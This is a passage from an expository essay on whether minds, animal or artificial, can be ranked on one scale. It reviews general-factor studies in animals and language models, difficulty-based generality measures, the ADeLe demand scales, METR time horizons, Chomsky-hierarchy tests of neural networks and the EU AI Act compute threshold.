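Morreau, writing about overall similarity, doubts that there are any exchange rates between different kinds of similarity. He borrows an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A book bound in blue morocco, a kind of goatskin, is more like one in red morocco than a book in blue calfskin is. But we may have no way to compare the difference between blue and red with the difference between morocco and calf. Similarly, if someone who looks like you gains a little weight, it is hard to believe that any change in his temperature would restore the original likeness.

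Defining "more advanced" as "closer to humans" doesn't remove the need to choose weights, because it determines what counts as perfect resemblance but not how much each departure from it matters. Suppose people score 10 on all three abilities. A falls short by 1, 7 and 4 points, and B by 4, 3 and 5, so each is 12 points away in total. We still have to decide whether A's poor memory counts as a bigger difference from humans than B's slower learning.

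Morreau allows that people can sometimes make up exchange rates to suit their purposes. For example, car enthusiasts and their lawyers could decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean crashed. He denies that we could decide in this way whether a person is you. Calling a mind "more advanced" seems more like the car case. An employer can decide how much memory matters for a job, and we need not treat her decision as a discovery about minds.

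Chollet bases the weights on human life, and Legg and Hutter base them on the length of computer programs. A biologist could instead base them on how much each ability helps a honeybee bring back nectar. If learning speed mattered most to foraging bees and memory very little, A would rank above B and C would still be last, however much human employers valued memory.

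## Whether abilities rise and fall together

The choice of weights matters most when two systems have opposite strengths. If systems that did well at one thing usually did well at everything else, most weights would produce similar rankings, and we would lose little by using a single score. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers have since looked for it in animals and language models.

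### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers check whether abilities rise and fall together by giving many subjects the same tests and calculating the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests rise exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. If nearly all the correlations are positive, a single variable may account for much of the variation in scores. Psychologists call this variable a general factor, or *g*.

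The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between subjects as possible. This combination is the first component. If there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, it accounts for this share of the total variation:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If three tests all correlate at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for two thirds of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the share would be one third even if the tests were unrelated. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside variation that belongs to one test alone, so it tends to give lower percentages.

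The table shows what different levels of correlation imply for a ranking on ten abilities, assuming every pair of abilities is equally correlated and the scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation between abilities | Variation captured by the first component | Pairs in which whoever is better at one ability is also better at a given other | Pairs in which one subject dominates the other |
|---|---|---|---|
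| 0 | 10% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 56% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 75% | 35% |

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). This positive correlation is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. Even so, if ranking one person above another required a higher score on all ten of ten abilities, fewer than one pair of people in five could be ranked. The order within the other pairs could depend on how the abilities are weighted.

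A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, not whether any one member's abilities are even. Suppose half the bees in a hive score 10 for finding their way home and 2 for matching samples after a long wait, while the other half score 9 and 1. A single factor accounts for all the variation, even though every bee is much better at finding its way home. For the same reason, language models can have a strong general factor even if each has an uneven profile, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. A hive of identical bees would have no general factor, however versatile they were, because their scores wouldn't vary.

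### How general one mind is

Correlations across a population cannot measure generality in an individual. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the difficulty of the problems that the individual solves. Under this proposal, an agent is fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

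Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's rate of success on problems of difficulty $h$. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under the curve of $\psi$, and its spread $S$ measures how far the curve departs from a single sharp drop:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. A patchy agent solves half the problems at every level, perhaps because it can't handle the ones that involve numbers. Both have a capability of 5, but the steady agent has a spread of 0 and infinite generality, while the patchy agent has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised scale from −1 to 1, on which an agent scores 0 if its success is unrelated to difficulty.

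They applied this to 496 people who each tried 23 mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variation in scores, so there was no dominant general factor. Yet the average normalised generality was 0.31, and some people were very general. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued letter sequences of the kind used in the C-test. Two programs that look for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult sequences that followed such patterns but failed easy ones that didn't.

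The measure needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can change the result. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, a type of decision tree was the most general program under one definition of difficulty, but a different method was under another. The same problem would arise with the honeybee, which can match samples after a short wait but not after a long one. She looks general if a longer wait counts as more difficult, because her successes then lie at the easy end of the scale. If difficulty ignores the wait, her successes and failures are mixed together and she looks patchy.

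### Differences within a species

Most animal studies have tested few subjects on few tasks. The best-known work is on mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) recounts that Louis Matzel and colleagues began in 2003 with 56 mice and five learning tasks, and that in several experiments the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variation. With five tasks, the formula above gives those percentages when the average correlation is only 0.23 to 0.29. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) adds that the mouse tasks are basically all spatial, so we should expect some correlation between them.

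Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a broader set of 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Performance on every task correlated positively with a general factor, but only at 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor accounted for 6% to 29% of the variation in any one task. The strongest correlation was with a test in which an experimenter hides food five times behind barrier A and then, in full view, behind barrier B. When two monkeys had different results on a task, estimates of their general ability ordered them correctly 64.5% of the time. Random scores did better in about 2% of simulations, so the factor is probably real, though weak.

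Dogs' abilities also seem to rise and fall together. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, gave 129 dogs seven cognitive tasks. After they removed measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, the first factor accounted for 30% of the common variation. Old dogs tend to do worse on many tasks, so age alone could produce correlations, but adjusting for it only lowered the figure to 28%. When the team retested 72 of the dogs, the model that best fitted the results had two narrower abilities, solving problems independently and learning associations, with a general factor above both.

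The pigeon results depended on whether the analysis included a test of pecking speed. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 birds on learning pairs of pictures, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecking a lit circle quickly. With all the tasks included, two components of similar size accounted for 36% and 32% of the variation, and neither was positively linked to every task. Without the speed test, every remaining score contributed positively to a first component that accounted for 44 to 45%. Flaim and Blaisdell had reason to doubt the speed test, which couldn't separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. But the analysis without it used only four scores, two of them from the same memory task. Four unrelated scores would give a first component of 25%, and chance correlations among so few birds would raise that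 further.

Researchers found two factors in song sparrows' test scores rather than a single general one, and not all the tasks were linked to the first. The scores changed a good deal from one year to the next, which Flaim and Blaisdell suggest may explain why no single factor appeared. Unreliable scores weaken correlations. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in their scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as 0.2.

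Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tasks about the physical and social world. Amici and colleagues report that one factor accounted for the chimpanzees' performance on spatial tasks and another for two physical and two social abilities, while the remaining abilities shared no factor. No single factor accounted for the children's performance either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the chimpanzees. But William Hopkins and two colleagues later found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees.

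A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, shows the overall pattern better than any one of these experiments. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) combined 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that correlation, if one animal does better than another of its species on one task, it would also do better on a second task about 56% of the time. Better tests might raise the correlation, but for now a single score for an individual animal leaves out most of what distinguishes it from others of its species.

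### Differences between species

The bee and the monkey are different species, and abilities that vary almost independently within a species could still rise together across species. Robert Deaner and colleagues tested this by combining published results on 24 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species) from nine types of experiment, including tool use and learning to reverse a choice. Genera that did better in one type of experiment tended to do better in the others.

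Amici and colleagues say that Deaner's general factor accounts for about 85% of the variation. Banerjee and colleagues, who used the same statistical model, treat 85% as the share of pairwise comparisons that the ranking predicted correctly, and compare it with their own 64.5% for tamarins. Banerjee's reading is more likely to be right, and it makes the result less striking, because tossing a coin would predict 50% of the comparisons correctly. The result still suggests that primate genera differ more in general ability than tamarins differ from one another. In a study of 62 primate species, Simon Reader and colleagues found that one factor accounted for over 65% of the variation in social learning, deception, tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food.

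Amici and colleagues thought such studies might exaggerate the general factor by using averages for whole species and combining experiments with different procedures. They therefore analysed individual results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks, collected with comparable procedures. The tasks covered self-control, memory, keeping track of food under moving cups, and choosing which cloth or string would bring food within reach. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variation, and differences specific to one of these four domains accounted for another 17%.

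The gap between 17% and 65% arises partly because averaging the results of many animals removes much of the luck and individual variation, so differences between species make up a larger share of the total. More importantly, the differences confined to particular domains were as large as the overall ones. If we ranked the seven species by a single score, we would lose about half the information about their differences.

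In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues covered far more species but far fewer tasks. They tested 567 animals of 36 species, including birds, rodents and elephants. One task was the test with food behind A and then B. In the other, an animal had to reach into the open end of a transparent tube instead of pushing at the food through the side. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than volume relative to body size. But both tasks test self-control, so the study can't show that other abilities follow brain volume in the same way.

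### Language models

Test scores correlate more strongly across language models than across animals or people. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and other knowledge. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. If one model did better than another on one test, it would also do better on a second test about three times in four. The correlations may be stronger partly because the tests were very reliable. Many had hundreds of questions, which would tire a person.

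Other researchers have found a different number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, roughly corresponding to reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the changing population of AI systems. Disagreements are to be expected if a general factor describes a population, because models from 2023 and models from 2026 need not vary in the same ways.

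Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines benchmark results into a single index, which now covers 41 benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that one component accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A much smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains "Claudiness" in the title. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

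Comparing models released years apart makes these correlations look stronger. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2019 on almost any test. Comparing models of about the same age helps show whether the abilities themselves are connected. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Within shorter periods, using four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% among eight models released up to March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that.

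Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, as some developers concentrate on long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to show it. The scores of four models can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The evidence would be much stronger if the decline appeared in a large group of recent models.

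The single dimension also fits less well once people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so they have no single place on a scale of difficulty. It proposes a model with four dimensions instead of one. A scale that ranks language models fairly well may therefore work poorly for comparing a language model with a person.

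### Other reasons why scores might rise together

A general factor may result from how researchers choose their tests. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. They found no significant general factor across the nine. But when they analysed every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets produced one, accounting for 28 to 35% of the variation. A researcher who had used one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants, with a figure close to those for dogs and mice.

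The tests for language models are also alike. Of the 12 that Ilić and Gignac used, nine came from the same multiple-choice collection, and none measured spatial ability. The European and American history tests correlated at 0.97, which makes them almost the same test. The shared format can't fully explain the correlations, however, because one mathematics test required models to write their own answers, and its correlations with the other 11 still averaged 0.68.

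Motivation could also explain why some animals do better across many tasks. Nearly all the tasks offer food, so a hungrier or bolder animal may do better at everything without being a better learner. Similarly, if Colombo and Scarf are right that some species need more carefully arranged conditions than others, a species that readily works with laboratory equipment will rank high on many tasks at once. Researchers can reduce the problem, although it is hard to measure how much an animal wants the food. Banerjee and colleagues tested only tamarins that left their home cage voluntarily, and Bognár and colleagues used separate tests to check whether active or curious dogs simply scored higher.

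Many animal tasks also depend on learning that one thing predicts another. In a later paper, van Horik and colleagues suggest that this process, associative learning, may account for performance on a range of tests. It would be a kind of common ability, but narrower than the word "intelligence" implies, and it might not help with tasks that require planning.

Correlations can even arise without any ability that all the tests share. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 explanation, each test draws on many small mental processes, and different tests draw on overlapping sets. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will typically share 25, which gives a correlation of 0.5, about the same as between people's scores on real tests. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although no single process affects every test. The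 factor could still be useful for ranking people, but it need not correspond to anything inside them.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why language models' abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers train models to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would be more informative. If the general factor predicted scores on it, that would favour the deep world, but outsiders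 seldom know what developers have prepared for.

### Knowing when not to answer

Some properties don't follow the overall ranking, even among the best models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in late 2026 that top-ranked models differed greatly in how often they guessed when they lacked the relevant fact.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, one answers 18 wrongly and declines to answer 12, while the other answers 3 wrongly and declines to answer 27. A test that counts only correct answers would rank them equal. It might also encourage guessing, since a wrong answer scores the same as a blank and a lucky guess earns a point.

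A model that often guesses may still be able to recognise what it doesn't know. Its developers may have trained it to attempt an answer whenever it can, and different training or instructions might make it guess less. The guessing may still matter to users. Those who check every answer may not mind it, but those who can't check have good reason to prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know, even if that model ranks lower overall.

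## Whether classifying capacities improves prediction

A list of a system's capacities improves prediction only if it predicts better than simpler guides. For a machine, the obvious ones are its average score on past tests and its size. An average score is a poor guide to single questions. For example, the language model DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Someone who knew only this figure would have to give it a 79.8% chance on every new problem of that kind, easy or hard. A classification of capacities should be able to separate the easy problems from the hard ones, preferably on tasks unlike those used to build it.

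### Eighteen scales of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this with 15 language models. Their method, ADeLe, describes questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure what makes a question harder without requiring a particular ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and "volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to work through it. The method also records, separately, how hard the answer is to guess.

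Each scale has a rubric that defines levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three examples per level. On the attention scale, finding an X in a row of O's is level 1, and finding ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport is level 4. The same question can rank high on one scale and 0 on another. In the Sally-Anne test, a girl leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the subject has to say where she will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about numbers.

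The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to give almost 290,000 ratings to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions themselves and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another had averaged 0.83 before the discussion, which shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently, though outsiders might agree less.

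To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale. They drop any question that makes a higher demand on another scale, because the model might fail it for that reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level, and define the ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

A model's score depends on both the model and the test, but its ability is meant to depend only on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3.

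The curve is less reliable at high levels, because few questions reach level 5 and the best models still answer many of those correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume that success falls to zero, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on this assumption.

### From a profile to a forecast

Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second ability is two levels too low, so we would expect the model to fail and could say why. Zhou and colleagues also tried turning such comparisons into probabilities. For each ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$, they calculate

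$$\sigma(a_i - d_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_i)}}$$

and then average the results. In the example, the four values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does, is 0.52. The formula therefore predicts roughly a coin toss where the explanation predicts failure, because the model's three strengths partly make up for its weakness.

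Their main results come from a different predictor, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each language model, using the 19 numbers for each question and a record of which questions the model had answered correctly, but not the ability profile.

Zhou and colleagues measured predictive accuracy mainly by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones. For "new tasks" and "new benchmarks", they left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data.

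| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| The average of the question's word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
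| The model's past average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the 19 numbers were no better than those from a language model trained to read the questions. They were better on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, their probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

The past average was an easy baseline to beat because it gives every question the same chance of success, so it doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones. The model's past average on each benchmark would have been harder to beat, at least on familiar tasks, because it would reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

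Much of the forecast also comes from features that have little to do with capacities. Atypicality, volume and guessability alone reached 0.644 on new benchmarks, and adding the ability and knowledge scales raised this to 0.747. Six numbers predicted success almost as well as all 19. So most of these scales fail Magnus's test of indispensability for predicting success on these benchmarks, although they may still help explain particular failures.

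The ability profile predicted less well than the forest. The best version of the averaging formula reached 0.757, compared with the forest's 0.839 on familiar tasks. Some loss is expected when 18 numbers summarize a model's results on 16,000 questions. But the profile is the part of the method most like a classification of minds, and the headline figures don't measure how well it predicts.

The forecasts were also worse for models trained to reason at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the set needs harder questions before it can be of much use for predicting the performance of today's models, which are far stronger than o1.

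The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This accuracy figure is a different measure from the AUROC of 0.88 that the 2025 version reported for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would already have been 71% accurate.

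In *Scales++*, a separate team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose a small but varied sample of questions from a large benchmark. They predicted a model's full score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests, from its answers to 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Other methods achieve similar accuracy but first need the results of many earlier models. This is good evidence that the scales capture real differences between questions, but predicting a score from a sample of the same benchmark is easier than predicting behaviour on something new.

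### How human the scales are

Zhou and colleagues drew their list of abilities from human psychology, animal research, and AI. They left out some human categories, such as auditory processing, because they were testing text models. But the levels of the knowledge scales roughly follow stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and the levels on every scale are spaced by how many people could answer correctly. As a rule of thumb, each level up should cut that number to a tenth. About three people in a hundred would get a level-2 question right, and about three in a thousand would get a level-3 question right.

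Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first, checked this rule in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They collected people's results on school tests and reasoning tests, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language. In these estimates, each step up the scale made success about 32 times rarer for volume, about 17 times for attention and about 5 times for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the factor was about 1, so a higher level hardly changed how many people were expected to succeed.

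These estimates are uncertain. Romero and colleagues tested the language models on cases with known answers, asking them to predict a whole group's results from a subgroup's. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, which was better than assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and followed the true results less closely than the subgroup's unadjusted scores did.

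Uneven steps between levels don't affect the random forest's predictions. A decision tree only checks whether a level is above or below a cut-off, so stretching a scale wouldn't change the result. Uneven steps do affect how we can interpret the profile. If a step in comprehension is much smaller than a step in attention, a model at level 4 on both isn't equally good at both in any useful sense. We therefore need the human reference to compare one ability with another, but not to predict whether a model will answer a question.

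### Capabilities inferred from scores

Zhou and colleagues define the abilities they measure in advance. Researchers can also infer capabilities from the pattern of scores across many models, the way psychologists extract a general factor. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this with about 100 public language models and called the results "observational scaling laws". Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the amount of computing used in training. They usually require training a series of models of different sizes, whereas Ruan and colleagues used models that already existed.

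They found that a few components accounted for nearly all the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. In simplified form, their model has two parts:

$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta \cdot S + \alpha, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

Here $S$ stands for a model's inferred capabilities, $C$ for the computing used to train it, and $E$ for its score on a more complex task. The second equation has different constants for each family $f$ of models, because some developers get more capability out of the same computing. The first has the same constants for every family, so two models with equal capabilities should do equally well on the complex task, even if one took ten times as much computing to train.

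Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to weaker models and used them to forecast the scores of stronger ones. Classifying capacities improved prediction here, since the inferred capabilities gave better forecasts than model size or training compute did. The researchers also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do at tasks that require a series of actions.

The forecasts are of average scores, but a user often wants to know how a model will do on one particular question. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the method works only for benchmarks on which earlier models have already been tested. The components depend on which models are in the sample, and researchers must interpret each component afterwards.

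### How long a task takes a person

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, grades tasks by a single property, the time they take a human expert. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

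In this formula $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Human time was a good guide to difficulty, since its logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success. The leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

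In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to show where the model began to fail. A model with a one-hour horizon still fails half of all one-hour tasks. In 2025, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon.

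The measure depends on whose completion times it uses. When METR paid contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that matched the contractors' pace would be much slower than the maintainers. Romero and colleagues also criticize the human sample as very specific.

The horizon also doesn't carry over well to other kinds of work, since it measures how much work a task contains but not what kind. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Another METR study found that even within software, passing tests doesn't mean the job is done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, often because of missing documentation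 or untidy code.

### A classification with no human in it

The hierarchy of formal automata ranks idealised machines by their memory, without reference to people. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested whether this ranking could predict what neural networks would learn. They sorted 15 tasks into four that need only a fixed number of internal states, four that need a stack, and seven that need more flexible memory. They then trained 20,910 networks of several types.

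Delétang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Testing on longer strings matters because a network can get short ones right by methods, such as memorisation, that fail on longer ones. Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the network was right at least 90% of the time on the longer strings.

The grouping predicted most of the results. Simple recurrent networks, which have no separate memory, solved all four tasks in the first group and none in the others. Recurrent networks with a stack also solved three of the four stack tasks, such as reversing a string. Only networks with a tape-like memory solved tasks in the last group, such as repeating a string. More training didn't help the other networks, even when they had learned the training examples perfectly.

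Some networks did worse than their place in the hierarchy would suggest. Transformers, the type behind most language models, did no better than chance at telling whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol, although a machine with two states can do this. The networks with a tape failed at multiplying binary numbers, which a tape makes possible in principle, so having enough memory doesn't mean that a network will learn to use it.

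Other networks did better than expected. Transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates) both learned to sort a string of digits, a task in the most demanding group. When a string has only a few different digits, a network can sort it by counting each one, and LSTMs are known to be good at counting. The formal class describes what a task requires in general, but this version had an easier solution.

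The classification therefore predicted failure better than success. It still predicted behaviour on strings that were not in any network's training data, and it did so without using human scores. However, its domain is narrow. It would be hard to say which class of automaton a person needs for tasks such as comforting a friend or choosing a school.

### Capacities that predict little

A careful classification can also fail, as in a study of self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue long-term goals. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues gave 522 adults 37 laboratory tasks and more than 20 questionnaires, which took each person about ten hours. In one typical task, people press a key as fast as they can when a shape appears, but hold back if a signal follows. The questionnaires asked, for example, how often people act without thinking.

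Eisenberg and colleagues found that questionnaires and tasks meant to measure self-regulation were hardly related. They then used each to predict outcomes such as smoking, drinking, obesity, debt and mental health, testing the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit them. The questionnaires predicted these outcomes modestly, while the tasks hardly predicted them at all.

Part of the gap may come from the method, because people also reported the outcomes themselves. Someone who likes to present himself as disciplined may do so when asked about his impulses and his drinking. Unstable task scores are a less likely explanation. People often got different results when they repeated a single task, but the combined scores that Eisenberg and colleagues used were fairly stable.

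The most plausible explanation is that a laboratory task measures what people can do when told to try, while a questionnaire records what they say they usually do. A heavy smoker may be excellent at holding back a key press, but his smoking depends more on what he usually does when nobody has asked him to show self-control.

The same distinction applies to machines. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call a system's tendencies its "propensities". In one example, a model that prefers red must choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. Even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot contains $200, only a strong preference does. More of a capacity never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak for the task. They therefore set a lower and an upper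 limit on the tendency for each task, and model success as likely only between the two.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then added three tendencies to the 18 demand scales: sociability, attitude to risk, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They tested 12 models on six existing benchmarks. The tendencies raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the training data, but by only 0.0015 on benchmarks included in it, which could easily be chance. These gains are small, but exam questions give a model little opportunity to socialize or take risks. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with other people, but they haven't tested this yet.

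### A legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a classification of capacities to determine which AI models need closer supervision. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with these capabilities counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety. Its provider must test it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

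The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A provider can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Act thus uses computing to predict a model's capabilities, which it then uses to predict harm. The main advantage of the threshold is that a developer can estimate the amount of computing before training begins, when there is no model to test.

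The first link is reasonable on average, but it can fail for particular models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of word fragments the model learns from. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion fragments, which gives $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek released a model with 32 billion parameters, made by training the existing model Qwen on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen had learned from about 18 trillion fragments, which gives $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on Zhou and colleagues' questions, while Llama-3.1-405B scored 68.3%.

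The smaller model was allowed to write answers about eight times as long, so it could do more computing after training, which the threshold doesn't include. It was also better at only some tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves its logic and mathematics even if it is small. Which of the two models deserves closer supervision depends on whether the feared harm requires more knowledge or more reasoning, and a single number for computing doesn't measure these separately.

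Predicting harm from capabilities is also difficult because the Act defines them relative to the most advanced models. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus may no longer match the most advanced models a year later, but it can still give that help. To predict that harm, a regulator needs to know whether the model can give the help and how readily it does so when asked.

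## How classifications of capacity mislead

Labels such as "has a theory of mind", "self-aware" or "human-level" are much harder to check than the EU's computing threshold for AI models, which anyone with the training figures can apply. People who use these labels may set the standard too high, misread a test, or draw conclusions that no test supports.

### Standards that people don't meet

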